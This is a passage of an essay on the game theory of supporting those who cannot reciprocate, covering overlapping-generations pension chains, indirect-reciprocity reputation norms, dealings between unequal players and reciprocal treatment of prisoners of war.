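Samuelson relied on what he called social contrivances, such as money and contract law, to make sure the next generation paid. Hammond (1975), in *Charity*, asked whether such giving requires altruism or only "cooperative egoism". He treated it as a game in which only later players can enforce a transfer, and found that egoists could still keep the transfers going.

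The British game theorist Ken Binmore gives a simple version in *Natural Justice* (2005). Only a mother and her daughter are alive at any time. Each woman bakes two loaves when young, then has a daughter and immediately becomes too old to bake. Bread does not keep, so she will eat in old age only if her daughter gives her a loaf. A mother cannot punish a daughter who refuses. Binmore calls a woman a conformist if she gives her mother a loaf exactly when her mother was a conformist.

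Consider Alice, her daughter Beatrice and her granddaughter Carol. If Alice was a conformist and Beatrice gives her nothing, Carol will give Beatrice nothing, because feeding Beatrice would make Carol a nonconformist and her own daughter would then refuse her. Suppose one loaf is worth 1 and two loaves eaten together are worth 1.41. A conformist who feeds her mother gets 2 over her life, while a woman who eats both loaves and then starves gets 1.41. A woman whose mother was selfish gets 2.41, because she keeps both loaves and still receives one in old age. A daughter therefore gains by carrying out the threat, and the equilibrium is subgame-perfect.

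Binmore's women deal with each successor only once. *Repeated Games Played by Overlapping Generations of Players* (Kandori 1992) considers organisations whose members have long but finite careers. It proves a folk theorem under which members can sustain almost any mutually beneficial pattern of conduct if their lives, and the periods in which they overlap, are long enough. A member about to retire has little to lose by shirking, so a workable rule cannot require much of her. Younger members have years of cooperation to lose, so the rule can make that cooperation conditional on their supporting her. Like other folk theorems, this one also allows patterns in which nobody supports her.

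### How sure a worker must be of her successor

Suppose a worker pays 1 now and can receive 1.5 when she is old. If she refuses, she keeps the 1 and gets nothing later. Let q be the chance that she will receive support if she pays. Paying is at least as good as refusing when

1.5q ≥ 1, which simplifies to q ≥ 2/3.

The worker receives support only if a successor exists, knows what she did and applies the rule. If these conditions are independent and each has a 0.9 chance of being met, the chance that all three are met, q, is about 0.73 and the norm holds. If each has a 0.85 chance, q is about 0.61 and she does better by keeping her money, even though each condition is likely to be met.

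The threshold also depends on the size of the next generation. In the table, a unit is worth the same at any age.

| Workers for each old person | Units an old person receives | Lowest q at which paying is worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.67 |
| 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | none |

As birth rates fall, a worker needs more confidence that her successors will support her if she is to keep supporting the old. The old may need the food more than the table assumes, which would lower the thresholds. In Binmore's story each mother has only one daughter, but a woman gives up 0.41 to gain 1, so a confidence (q) of 0.41 is enough.

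All these figures are for a worker who will get nothing if she refuses to pay. Suppose instead that there is a 0.4 chance that her daughter will feed her out of love, whether or not she paid. Paying can then raise her chance of support by at most 0.6, which is worth 0.9 to her, less than the 1 she pays. Affection may keep many old people fed, but it weakens the selfish reason for paying if children extend it to parents who neglected their own.

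### When everyone knows who will be last

The Economist says of schemes in which each generation supports the one before it, "If the scheme must ever end, it cannot even start." Suppose everyone knows that the tenth generation will have no children. Its members will get nothing in old age whatever they do, so they pay nothing. The ninth generation can foresee this, so it has no reason to pay either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier generation, back to the first.

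That is true if people know when the scheme will end, or know a date by which it must have ended, but not of every scheme that must end at some point. Suppose each generation has a 0.9 chance of being followed by another. The chain is certain to break eventually, after ten generations on average, but no worker ever knows that she is in the last one. If she is sure that any successor will know her record and apply the rule, her q is 0.9, well above the threshold of 2/3. A chain that lasts three generations on average would just meet the threshold.

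Workers who are certain that the next government will abolish the pension are in the same position as a last generation, even though the population will continue. They have a reason not to pay, because they will not receive a pension themselves. Their parents would have had the same reason if they had foreseen the abolition.

### When a successor cannot judge a refusal

Binmore's rule requires a daughter to refuse a selfish mother, so a refusal may either break the rule or follow it. Suppose that each woman can see only whether her own mother gave away a loaf. Alice was selfish, and her daughter Beatrice is deciding whether to feed her. Beatrice's own daughter, Carol, can't tell whether a refusal would be justified. If Carol will punish any refusal, Beatrice does better to feed Alice, whose selfishness then goes unpunished. But if Carol will excuse them all, Beatrice never has to feed anyone.

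Seeing further back does not solve the problem. Carol might also know how Alice behaved, but whether Alice was selfish depends on how Alice's mother had behaved, and so on. Suppose each woman can see what the last five did. By the time her daughter decides whether to feed her, the daughter can no longer see the earliest of those five acts, so she cannot reward or punish her mother for how she responded to it. The mother therefore has no reason to respond to it. The same argument then applies to the next earliest act, until nobody responds to anything. Bhaskar (1998), in *Informational Constraints and the Overlapping Generations Model*, found that even mild limits on what people know about the past rule out transfers in Samuelson's model, as long as each person follows a definite rule. Yoon (2001), in *An Anti-folk Theorem in Overlapping Generations Games with Limited Observability*, reached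 a similar result for certain classes of games in which newcomers see only recent history.

Bhaskar also found that transfers can survive if people choose partly at random. With the payoffs of 1 and 1.5, a daughter might always support a mother who supported her own mother, and support one who did not with a chance of 1/3. Supporting her mother then raises a worker's own chance of later support from 1/3 to 1, which leaves her indifferent between supporting and refusing, and so willing to follow the same odds. But a daughter who slightly enjoys giving will give, and one who slightly resents it will refuse, whatever their mothers did. Bhaskar showed that small random differences of this kind destroy the equilibrium. Bhaskar, Mailath and Morris (2012), in *A Foundation for Markov Equilibria in Sequential Games with Finite Social Memory*, later extended the analysis to a much wider class of games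 with limited memory.

Each of these results assumes that nobody keeps a reliable summary of the past. Carol would not need the family history if the village kept a list of women in good standing and left Beatrice on it when she refused to support a selfish mother. Someone would have to judge each refusal correctly when it happened, and later generations would have to trust the list. Money can partly replace such a list. If workers receive a token for feeding an old person, and feed only old people who have one, they don't need to know how anyone behaved. A worker whose own mother has no token can earn one by feeding somebody else's mother.

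Binmore (2007) notes in *The Origins of Fair Play* that the folk theorem also requires people to be able to watch one another easily, as members of small hunter-gatherer bands presumably could. He adds that they will hoard food secretly if they think they can get away with it. Seabright, in *The evolution of fairness norms*, objects that Binmore's purely self-interested people need this monitoring to be very reliable. He also argues that if monitoring had been reliable enough to enforce cooperation, intuitions about justice would have brought no advantage, which makes it hard to explain why they evolved.

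### Whether the workers could agree to stop

The two farmers could agree to tap the well because they needed nobody else's cooperation. Workers who want to stop supporting the old, however, will later need support from people who are still children. They would profit most by giving today's old nothing and announcing a new scheme that starts with their own generation.

Cigno explains why their children would ignore the announcement. He models what he calls a family constitution, an unwritten rule that sets what each adult must give her parent and each of her children. Under this rule, nobody owes anything to a parent who broke it. If a woman gives her parent nothing and then proposes a fresh start, her children do better by keeping to the old rule, under which they owe her nothing, than by accepting the new one, which would require them to support her. The argument works only if the old rule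 is still worth obeying and no other self-enforcing rule would be better for all the later generations. If both conditions hold, the old have some protection, which the old man with the well lacked, against an agreement among the workers.

The workers can still abandon the rule if they find a better way to provide for themselves. Suppose an adult must give her parent 3, spends 1 on raising each of three children and later receives 3 from each child. Each child returns three times what she spent on him, but she can claim from her children only if she has paid her parent, so in all she pays 6 and receives 9. If a bank will turn her 6 into 10, she does better to save. In Cigno's model, a rise in interest rates reduces the number of family rules that can survive, while a rise in wages increases it. The model is crude about family life, since the self-interested people who choose to save have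 no children. But the danger to the old is real, because the first generation to rely on the bank loses nothing by leaving its parents unsupported, although those parents had supported their own.

### Affection, law and the power of the old

Old people receive support in most societies, as one would also expect if their children loved them or the law required it. Cigno reports that the statistical tests he published with Giannelli, Rosati and Vuri in 2004 do not appear to reject the hypothesis that family constitutions constrain what people do. This is rather weak evidence, because the same data may fit several other explanations equally well.

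The evidence is stronger against one simple account of affection, in which family members care about one another so completely that they behave like a single person. If that were true, taking money from a son to pay his mother a pension would change nothing, because she would give it back to him. Feigenbaum and Li (2012), in *Intergenerational Bargaining and Inter Vivos Transfers*, point out that families do not offset Social Security, the American public pension, in this way. Altonji, Hayashi and Kotlikoff tested the same prediction in *Parental Altruism and Inter Vivos Transfers* (1997), using an American survey that followed both parents and their adult children. For parents who were already giving money to a child, they estimated the effect of moving one dollar of income from the child to the parents. Complete altruism implies that the parents would give the child a dollar more, but the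 estimated increase was less than 13 cents. People may love their parents without treating the family's money as a common fund, so the finding does not show that they support their parents for selfish reasons.

Some old people can also reward or punish their children directly. In *The Strategic Bequest Motive* (1985), Bernheim, Shleifer and Summers found that adult children in the United States had more contact with parents who had more wealth to leave, but only in families with at least two children. This is what one would expect if parents can credibly threaten to favour another child. *Cultural Transmission, Technology, and Treatment of the Elderly* (2024) also stresses property rights in its model of how societies treat the old. A parent with a farm to bequeath is not weak in the relevant sense, and her children's visits are evidence of direct reciprocity.

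A state can legally compel workers to contribute to public pensions, so no worker's payment has to depend on what she expects from her successors. Her expectations may still affect how she votes. Cigno cites an argument by Browning (1975) that direct democracy produces larger pensions than would be best for a typical person over her whole life, because children cannot vote. A voter of sixty has few contributions left to make and many years of pension ahead, so she has a selfish reason to vote for generous pensions. Old people can also vote, a power that Binmore's mothers lack.

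None of these findings isolates the effect of a person's treatment of her own parents on what her children later do for her, which is what distinguishes the chain from rival explanations. A test would need to compare the old-age support received by people who looked after their parents with that received by people who neglected them, controlling for wealth, affection and the law.

### People who were never able to contribute

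The chain fits old age unusually well. By the time old people need help, nearly all of them have worked and built up a record, and nearly all the workers who judge that record expect to grow old and need help themselves. Anyone who wants to extend the argument to other weak agents, such as outdated AI systems, has to find equivalents for both the record and the judges' expectation of needing help.

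Children are in the opposite position, since they have contributed nothing yet but will be the next workers. Cigno notes that Samuelson's model leaves out childhood, and quotes the economist Martin Shubik's explanation that Samuelson thought child support was purely instinctive. Cigno doubts that instinct is enough, because societies have laws and norms to ensure that children get adequate support. He observes that adults who will depend on the next generation have a selfish interest in its survival.

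A person with a profound disability from birth has made no contributions to reward and will make none. In Cigno's model, raising her costs her parent as much as raising any other child and brings the parent nothing in old age. Under the token scheme, she would never earn a token. The rule could still require workers to support her, and their successors would then refuse to support anyone who neglected her. If this adds 0.2 to the 1 that each worker gives, the threshold for q rises from 2/3 to 0.8. When q is between these values, workers can sustain support for the old but not for both the old and her. Above 0.8 they can sustain either rule, but each worker is better off under the one that leaves her out.

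The chain of support between generations offers one way to include disabled people that the workers' insurance scheme lacked, because prospective parents do not yet know whether their child will be disabled. If they care what happens to the child after they die, they have a reason to support the disabled children of the generation before them, so that the next generation will support theirs. Their motive is affection for their child, and reciprocity between generations continues the child's support after their deaths. But if successors apply the rule strictly, they will owe nothing to a disabled woman whose parents refused to contribute, and she will lose her support because of a choice she did not make.

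## Reputation and the agent who never gives

The disabled woman lost her support because of her parents' record of refusing to contribute. Most communities also keep track of what each person does for others, so someone who can never give will soon have a poor record of her own. Economists and biologists have modelled how such records sustain cooperation, but nearly always in populations where everyone can give. Adding a member who cannot give to these models shows how the same rules would treat her.

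### From an act to a reputation

*Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information* (Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) describes the usual model. In each round, two members of a population are picked at random, one as donor and one as recipient. The donor can give up a payoff c to give the recipient a benefit b. Observers use a rule to judge what the donor does and assign the donor a new reputation, good or bad. The recipient's reputation does not change. When the donor later becomes a recipient, the new donor looks at that reputation before deciding whether to help.

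In this model, people lose a good reputation by failing to give when their turn comes, not by needing help. The old man with the well would therefore keep his forever if the village never treated him as a donor.

In 1998 the mathematical biologists Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund worked out how much people must know about one another for indirect reciprocity to last. Let q now be the chance that a donor knows the recipient's reputation, and suppose that donors help everyone except those they know to be bad. Over one turn as donor and one as recipient, a villager who follows this practice pays c and receives b. A villager who never gives pays nothing, and receives b only from donors who have not heard about him, so he can expect b(1 − q). Giving is the better policy when

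b − c > b(1 − q), which simplifies to q > c/b.

This condition is almost the same as the one for direct reciprocity, but with the chance of being known in place of the chance of meeting again. At c = 1 and b = 3, more than a third of donors must know a villager's reputation. An agent who cannot give has no policy to choose, but it still receives b(1 − q), which is 2 when a third of donors know its record and 0.3 when nine-tenths do. As the village's information improves, able people have more reason to be generous, but this agent receives less.

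### Why simple scoring breaks down

Nowak and Sigmund's simplest judging rule is image scoring. *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity* explains that under this rule a donor's reputation depends only on whether they helped, regardless of the recipient's reputation. Olof Leimar and Peter Hammerstein showed in 2001 why such a rule is unlikely to last.

Suppose Tom refuses to help a known shirker and loses his own good reputation as a result. The next person who could help Tom then refuses, and onlookers think less of that person too. A single mistake can spread this way until hardly anyone has a good reputation. If Tom foresees this, he does better to help the shirker, because his future depends on his own reputation and not on the shirker's. But if everyone reasons like Tom, shirkers receive as much help as anyone else and have no reason to change.

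This flaw would benefit an agent who cannot give. Tom would carry water to the old man for the same reason he helps the shirker, because people are watching. But the benefit would not last. Once people gain from shirking, more of them shirk, and fewer and fewer donors remain to reward Tom for his score.

Sugden's rule of good standing removes the flaw, but it requires observers to know the recipient's reputation as well as the donor's act. They can also consider the donor's earlier reputation. A rule for judging donors that uses all three must cover eight situations, since the donor may be good or bad, the recipient may be good or bad, and the donor may help or refuse. There are 256 such rules. Combined with the 16 possible rules for when to help, they make 4,096 strategies.

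Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa searched through these strategies and found eight that keep cooperation stable, now known as the "leading eight". All eight assign the donor the same reputation in five of the situations. Any donor who helps a good recipient becomes good, any donor who refuses one becomes bad, and a good donor who refuses a bad recipient stays good. The strategies differ when a good or bad donor helps a bad recipient, and when a bad donor refuses one. Each of these three cases has two possible results, which gives eight rules.

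### The leading eight applied to an agent who cannot give

Suppose an agent who cannot give joins the village with a good name. When its turn comes to donate to a recipient in good standing, it gives nothing, and the observers judge it bad under all eight rules, whatever its reason for not giving. From then on, a good donor can refuse to help it without losing his own good name.

What happens to it next depends mainly on two of the disputed cases. The table shows them alongside a result from Hilbe and colleagues, who let each rule compete with two simpler strategies, always helping and never helping. Their simulated population had 50 members, who tended to copy the more successful ones. Recipients gained five times what helpers gave up, and onlookers had a 90% chance of seeing each act and a 5% chance of misreading it.

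| Rule | Good donor who helps a bad recipient | Bad donor who refuses a bad recipient | Share of the time the population used the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | stays good | stays bad | 30.0% |
| L2, consistent standing | becomes bad | stays bad | 89.1% |
| L3, simple standing | stays good | becomes good | 0.5% |
| L4 | stays good | becomes good | 0.1% |
| L5 | becomes bad | becomes good | 0.5% |
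| L6, stern judging | becomes bad | becomes good | 0.0% |
| L7, staying | stays good | stays bad | 24.4% |
| L8, judging | becomes bad | stays bad | 50.0%, with no cooperation |

L3 and L4 suit the agent best. A kind neighbour can help it without losing her good reputation, and it recovers its own whenever it happens to be paired with a bad recipient, because its inability to give then looks like a justified refusal. L5 and L6 also let it recover its reputation this way. Hilbe and colleagues also simulated groups in which a third of the members followed one of the eight rules, a third always helped and a third never did. The rule's followers thought well of the non-helpers 31% of the time under L3 and L4, 42% under L5 and 50% under L6. These non-helpers were selfish, but observers would have judged members who were unable to give in the same way.

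An agent who never gives can regain a good name only by refusing a bad recipient. If one recipient in twenty is bad, the agent has a good name about a twentieth of the time. The same leniency also makes these four rules fail, because when selfish people are common, they often meet, refuse one another and gain good names. The population used each of the four rules less than 1% of the time.

Consistent standing did best by far, but it is about the worst of the eight for an agent who cannot give. The agent has no way to regain good standing, and any donor in good standing who helps it loses theirs. It can expect help only from donors in bad standing, who can redeem themselves by helping anyone. Stern judging, which Pacheco and colleagues found so robust, also penalises donors in good standing who help such an agent. Under either rule, a neighbour in good standing who carries water to the old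 man spends the effort and then loses other people's help.

In biology, a phenotypic defector is an individual that would cooperate but is unable to. In 1999 Arnon Lotem, Michael Fishman and Lewi Stone argued that such individuals can help to sustain cooperation among everyone else. In a village where everybody gives, people who help without checking reputations do as well as those who check, and they may become so numerous that shirkers can live off them. If some members can never give, indiscriminate helpers waste help on them and so do worse than people who check. This stabilises cooperation only because the people who check refuse to help those who can't give.

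Letting donors choose their recipients is unlikely to help an agent that never gives. *Partner Choice Drives the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity* (Roberts, 2015) models donors who can help anyone in their group or nobody. This produced almost maximal cooperation because what individuals received depended almost perfectly on what they gave. An agent that gives nothing would presumably receive next to nothing.

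### Telling inability from refusal

The village can protect such an agent by changing its judging rule so that the agent does not count as a donor. The agent then keeps the good name it began with, as inactive members do in Vanderschraaf's game. Anyone who refuses to help it has refused a good recipient and so loses his own good name under all eight rules.

This leaves able villagers worse off, because some of the people they help will never help anyone. If a fraction u of the village cannot give, an able villager receives b(1 − u) on average instead of b, and the condition on knowledge becomes q > c/[b(1 − u)]. At c = 1 and b = 3, the threshold rises from 0.33 to about 0.42 when a fifth of the village cannot give, and to 0.67 when half cannot. When two-thirds or more cannot give, even perfect knowledge does not meet the condition.

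The change requires observers to recognise a class of agents as well as know their records. A villager who gives nothing because she has nothing looks like one who is holding back, unless people know what she has. *Invisible inequality leads to punishing the poor and rewarding the rich* (Hauser, Kraft-Todd and colleagues, 2019) describes what happens when people don't know this.

An exemption for the unable also gives able people a reason to pretend. Suppose a villager feigns weakness and receives b in every round without ever paying c, until his neighbours find him out and never help him again. Let p be the chance that they find him out after any given round. Pretending is worth b/[1 − w(1 − p)] to him and honest giving is worth (b − c)/(1 − w), so honesty is at least as good when

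p ≥ c(1 − w)/[w(b − c)].

At c = 1, b = 3 and w = 0.9, the neighbours need only a 6% chance of exposing an impostor each round to deter him. At w = 0.5 they need a 50% chance, and if w is below 1/3 no amount of checking will deter him. A settled village can therefore deter impostors even if it is rather bad at spotting them. Wrongly condemning people who are truly unable to give is a more serious problem. If the village makes this mistake with 2% of them each round, half will have lost their protection within 35 rounds, and they cannot earn it back by giving.

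*Deception Undermines the Stability of Cooperation in Games of Indirect Reciprocity* gives a further reason to worry about impostors, although it does not examine feigned weakness. In its simulations, deceptive strategies destroyed agreement about who was good and who was bad, and cooperation collapsed. The collapse occurred across the norms and settings studied, though some norms delayed it more than others. If feigned weakness had the same effect, it would harm honest members as well as the weak.

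### When the neighbours disagree

Ohtsuki and Iwasa assumed that everyone agrees about everyone else's reputation. Hilbe and colleagues dropped this assumption and let each member keep a private list of who was good and who was bad. Suppose Ann misreads an act of Bill's and now thinks he is bad, while everyone else thinks he is good. When she refuses to help him, she believes she is following the rule, but the others see her refuse a good man and judge her bad. Later, those who think badly of Ann will refuse her, and anyone who still thinks well of her will judge them bad for it.

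The effect differs greatly by rule. Under stern judging, reputations eventually become random, and under L8 everyone comes to regard everyone else as bad. Consistent standing always recovers from a single disagreement, but so slowly that new errors build up in the meantime. Even where consistent standing was common, the cooperation rate seldom exceeded 65%. When everyone followed it and saw every act, the rate still fell below 70% once they misread more than 5% of acts.

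With an exemption for inability, the neighbours can also disagree about who qualifies. Suppose Ann believes that the old man cannot work, while Bill thinks that he is pretending and therefore in bad standing. If they both use stern judging, a good farmer who brings the old man water looks good to Ann and bad to Bill, and refusing reverses these judgments. Under L1, L3, L4 or L7, a good farmer who brings the water looks good to both, because these rules do not penalise a good donor for helping a bad recipient. This makes them much safer for anyone who helps a person whose inability is in doubt. L1 and L7 also sustained some cooperation in the simulations, though the population used them less than a third of the time.

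Hilbe and colleagues point out that the people in their model never talk to each other. Gossip can bring opinions back into line, and they suggest that norms which fail under private information may sustain full cooperation when people share and discuss what they know. A public statement that the old man is unable to work would align opinions about his class, provided that people trusted whoever made it. *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* proposes instead that people keep a graded score rather than a verdict of good or bad. An isolated misreading then does less damage, but someone who never gives cannot raise a low score through good deeds.

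### Punishment can uphold either rule

A village might have a rule that excuses people who are unable to give or one that condemns them, and either rule could last. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson showed in 1992 that people can stabilise almost any rule of conduct, whether or not it benefits the group, if they punish those who break it and those who fail to punish.

Suppose a village has ten members, and each of the other nine imposes a loss of 0.2 on anyone who breaks the rule. A member who breaks it loses 1.8, so she will comply whenever she would lose less by complying. If she loses 0.5 by carrying water to the old man, she will still carry it when the rule requires it, and if she loses 0.5 by keeping away from him because she is fond of him, she will still keep away when the rule requires that. She will also punish others who break the rule, even if she loses 0.05 by doing so, because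 she would lose 1.8 if she failed to punish them. None of these choices depends on whether the rule helps or harms the old man.

The folk theorem allows harmful norms among patient players. Boyd and Richerson's argument extends this to fairly large groups and helps explain how a cruel rule survives when most people dislike it. Each villager may privately wish to help the old man and still punish anyone who does. The mechanism gives a protective norm no advantage over a cruel one, so which one a village has depends on its history and on how its people judge one another.

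### How people judge one another in experiments

In 2000 Claus Wedekind and Manfred Milinski tested indirect reciprocity with 79 students, who had repeated chances to give money to one another. A gift was worth more to the recipient than it cost the donor. Donors knew that the recipient would never have a chance to repay them, but they could see how often the recipient had given to others. They gave more often to people who had been generous. *Reputation Effects in Public and Private Interactions* cites 16 experimental studies for the finding that people help those who help others.

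Part of this generosity is a signal to onlookers. Dirk Engelmann and Urs Fischbacher (2009) separated this motive from the wish to reward generosity in a helping game where only half of the players could build a public reputation at a time. Players whose gifts would go unrecorded still favoured recipients with good records, so some of them were rewarding generosity for its own sake. But players gave substantially more when they could build a reputation, and those who gave strategically earned more than those who did not. A strategic donor might well help someone who can never repay him, depending on whether onlookers would admire the gift or, as under stern judging, hold it against him.

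*Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* explains that the earlier results were compatible with either scoring or standing, so Milinski and colleagues later ran a study in which they secretly instructed one player in each group never to give. People who judge by standing should excuse anyone who refuses this player, while people who judge by scoring should mark the refuser down. The participants behaved more as scoring predicts. If people generally judge this way, without considering who was refused, then refusing even a person who never gives puts one's own reputation at some risk, and this gives the weak some protection.

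Yamamoto, Suzuki and Umetani (2020), in *Justified defection is neither justified nor unjustified in indirect reciprocity*, asked people to judge scenarios from daily life. Participants withheld judgement on justified refusals, rating them neither good nor bad, whereas in theory cooperation is stable only if people rate them good. People with this attitude would not praise a farmer for refusing the old man, but they would not necessarily blame him. Participants in both experiments were not told that the person who never gave was unable to, so the results don't show whether people make the exemption without prompting. Studies that try to extract judging rules from language models will have the same gap if their scenarios include only refusals and no one who is unable to give.

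### Dealings between unequals

Many relationships have no outside observers, and the weaker party may be able to give something. Hauser, Hilbe and colleagues studied direct reciprocity in such cases in *Social dilemmas among unequals* (2019), using a public goods game. In each round the players receive tokens and decide how many to put into a common pot. The experimenters multiply each contribution by the contributor's productivity and divide the pot equally among the players.

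Take two players whose productivity is 1.6. Each token that a player contributes returns 0.8 to him and 0.8 to his partner, so he saves 0.2 by keeping it. If he keeps all his tokens, his partner can respond by contributing nothing from then on, which costs him 0.8 for each token the partner has. For the richer player, contributing everything is worthwhile only when

w ≥ (richer player's tokens)/(4 × poorer player's tokens).

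If each player has 50 tokens, full cooperation requires w to be at least 0.25. If they have 75 and 25, w must be at least 0.75, and if the richer player has more than 80 of the 100 tokens, full cooperation is impossible at any w. Hauser and colleagues prove that every game of this type has a limit on the richest player's share of the resources, beyond which that player cannot have sufficient reason to cooperate.

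They tested the theory on 436 people recruited online and matched in pairs for at least 20 rounds. The table gives their five treatments and the lowest w at which their formula allows full cooperation.

| Treatment | Tokens per round | Productivity | Lowest w for full cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full equality | 50 and 50 | 1.6 and 1.6 | 0.25 |
| Unequal tokens | 75 and 25 | 1.6 and 1.6 | 0.75 |
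| Unequal productivity | 50 and 50 | 1.9 and 1.3 | 0.37 |
| Richer player more productive | 75 and 25 | 1.9 and 1.3 | 0.23 |
| Poorer player more productive | 25 and 75 | 1.9 and 1.3 | none |

The participants' behaviour followed these thresholds fairly closely. Both players mostly cooperated in the three treatments with low thresholds, and pairs gained most when the richer player was also the more productive. Cooperation was much less consistent when only the tokens were unequal, and it broke down when the poorer player was the more productive. In 12.4% of the rounds in that last treatment, the poorer player put in all 25 of her tokens and the richer one matched her with 25 of his 75. Her higher productivity did not help her much, because he responded to the amount she could withhold, which was small.

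The game can also include a third person who has no tokens but takes an equal share of the pot. If the other two have 50 tokens each and a productivity of 1.6, they can still sustain full cooperation, but w must be at least 0.875 instead of 0.25. The third person benefits because the rules prevent the others from excluding him. If they could divide the pot between themselves, each would be better off doing so, just as the providers were under the rival convention.

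These calculations assume that people give in order to receive. Chen and Saxe (2026), in *Expectations of Reciprocal Generosity Are Specific to Equal Relationships*, tested whether people expect generosity to be returned. In six online experiments with 599 American adults, they compared reciprocity, where the recipient gives next time, with precedent, where the same person gives again.

In one experiment, 59 participants read 18 everyday scenarios, such as one colleague buying another coffee, and rated what the characters would expect to happen next on a scale from 1 to 7. When the two had equal power and status, reciprocity (the recipient gives next) averaged 4.75 and precedent (the same person gives again) averaged 4.49. When the relationship was unequal, reciprocity fell to 3.48 and precedent rose to 5.25. In a further experiment that specified who ranked higher, the rating for precedent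 was about the same whether the superior (4.87) or the subordinate (4.86) had been generous. The pattern also appeared with familiar relationships such as uncle and nephew, although the difference was smaller.

Chen and Saxe then had people play for money with simulated partners. In the costlier version, a player earned two points for receiving a favour, one for doing it, and nothing if both players chose the same role. After a successful first round with a partner of higher or lower rank, participants tended to keep the same roles, even when this meant earning less than the partner again. They were more inclined to swap roles with equals, although both players would earn nothing if only one of them swapped.

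Precedent could protect a weaker agent in a way that reciprocity cannot, because the weaker agent can expect further help without giving anything back. It could also lead to the resentment that Sugden describes, since someone a stronger party has regularly helped has good reason to expect the help to continue. The evidence for this is indirect. The weaker characters in these experiments could give, none of the experiments tested what happens when a stronger party stops giving, and the participants all came from one country. Participants also rated superiors as slightly less likely to repeat a favour when it benefited the recipient much more than the giver, which is the kind of help a very weak agent needs.

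Much would also depend on who gives first. In the games with simulated partners, participants generally began by giving when they were of equal or lower rank, but not when they ranked higher than their partners. If the weaker party gives first, precedent leads both to expect the weaker party to keep giving.

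## Prisoners of war, protected by a state that can retaliate

A soldier who has surrendered is about as weak as the old man with the well. His captors can starve or shoot him with little loss to themselves, and he can't retaliate. But his own army may be holding some of their comrades. If it treats those prisoners as his captors treat him, the captors have a selfish reason to feed him.

Unlike the old man, a captured soldier may have a sponsor, a capable party that cares what happens to him and can return good or harm on his behalf.

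### How one group of captives protects another

The farmers' condition for restraint, w ≥ g/d, still applies, where w is now the chance that the war lasts another month, g is the gain from harm, and d is the damage done in return. When the victims can't do that damage themselves, a sponsor can, in this case the prisoners' own state. Suppose that each month a state saves 1 on each prisoner it neglects, and counts the neglect of each of its own captured soldiers as a loss of 3. If two such states hold equal numbers of prisoners, each does better to treat them properly as long as w is at least 1/3.

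The two sides seldom hold equal numbers of prisoners. If one state holds 100,000 and the other 20,000, the first would save 100,000 a month by neglecting its prisoners and lose only 60,000 through retaliation, so no value of w is high enough to restrain it. The second would save 20,000 and lose 300,000, so it has reason not to neglect its prisoners even if w is only 0.07. As Posner notes in *James Morrow, Order Within Anarchy*, a state may break the laws of war if it gains from ignoring them even when the enemy ignores them too.

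Two states with equal numbers of prisoners would both lose by agreeing to drop the rule, since each would save 1 on every prisoner it holds and lose 3 on every one of its own soldiers held by the other. The providers in the mutual aid scheme, by contrast, all gained by abandoning the vulnerable together. In this respect the prisoner is safer than the old man, as long as his state cares about him.

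States have selfish reasons to protect their captured soldiers. The political scientist James Morrow argues in *The Institutional Features of the Prisoners of War Treaties* (2001) that conscripts serve more willingly if they think their state will treat them fairly, which includes protecting them in captivity. Yet some states have disowned soldiers who surrendered. In August 1941 Stalin issued Order 270, which classed them as traitors who could be executed on their return. Japan taught its soldiers in training that it would regard them as dead if they were captured. Threats against such prisoners have little effect on their own state, which also has little reason to retaliate on their behalf.

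Captors have another reason for restraint, which applies even when the enemy holds no prisoners it could mistreat in return. Rumours of ill treatment spread quickly through armies, and soldiers who expect to die in captivity fight on in hopeless positions.

### Seeing into the enemy's camps

To enforce a reciprocal rule, a sponsor has to know whom the rule covers and how its captured soldiers are being treated. Uniforms identify the soldiers who are covered. Under the Geneva Conventions, neutral states known as protecting powers list the prisoners, carry their mail and inspect the camps. The Red Cross does much of this work when the warring states cannot agree on a neutral state. Japan kept the Red Cross away from American and Commonwealth prisoners in the first months of the Pacific war, and their governments took months, in some cases years, to learn how the Japanese were treating the prisoners.

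A surrendering soldier is in most danger between raising his hands and reaching a holding area, because nobody inspects the battlefield. Even well-disciplined armies kill some men who are trying to surrender. If a state answered every such killing in kind, it could start a feud that neither government wanted. Morrow therefore expects states to overlook small breaches, respond to large ones and leave each army to punish its own men.

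Retaliation can be direct. During the raid on Dieppe in 1942, Canadian soldiers tied the hands of some German prisoners. The Germans then bound Commonwealth prisoners, and the British bound German ones in return.

### How closely enemies match each other's conduct

Morrow tested the role of reciprocity statistically in *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (2007) and in his book *Order within Anarchy* (2014). The following figures come from a draft of the book, *The Laws of War as an International Institution* (2009), and may differ slightly from the printed ones.

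The data cover wars between states from the Boxer Rebellion to the Gulf War of 1991. Morrow and his assistants divided the laws of war into nine areas, including prisoners, civilians, the wounded, chemical and biological weapons, and aerial bombing. Each case records how one state treated one enemy in one area, such as how France treated German prisoners in the First World War. They graded compliance as full, high, low or none, with "none" meaning frequent major violations. Of 947 cases with direct evidence, 41% showed full compliance, 32% high, 21% low and 6% none.

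Morrow's comparison of the two sides leaves out declarations of war, which an enemy cannot answer in kind. Where he had evidence for only one side, he usually gave the other a standard grade. The percentages here are calculated from his counts.

| Enemy's compliance | Cases | Full compliance in return | High | Low | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 391 | 69% | 27% | 4% | 1% |
| High | 421 | 25% | 52% | 18% | 5% |
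| Low | 194 | 7% | 39% | 41% | 12% |
| None | 60 | 3% | 37% | 40% | 20% |

The two sides had the same grade in 580 of the 1,066 cases, or 54%. If their conduct had been unrelated, about a third would have matched. But even when the enemy ignored the rules altogether, 40% of states still complied fully or at a high level.

The grades cover whole wars, so we can't tell from them who was responding to whom. The dates of violations help a little. After one side committed a first violation, the other had almost a five-in-six chance of committing one in the same area within five days. Morrow cautions that this does not prove the second violation was retaliation.

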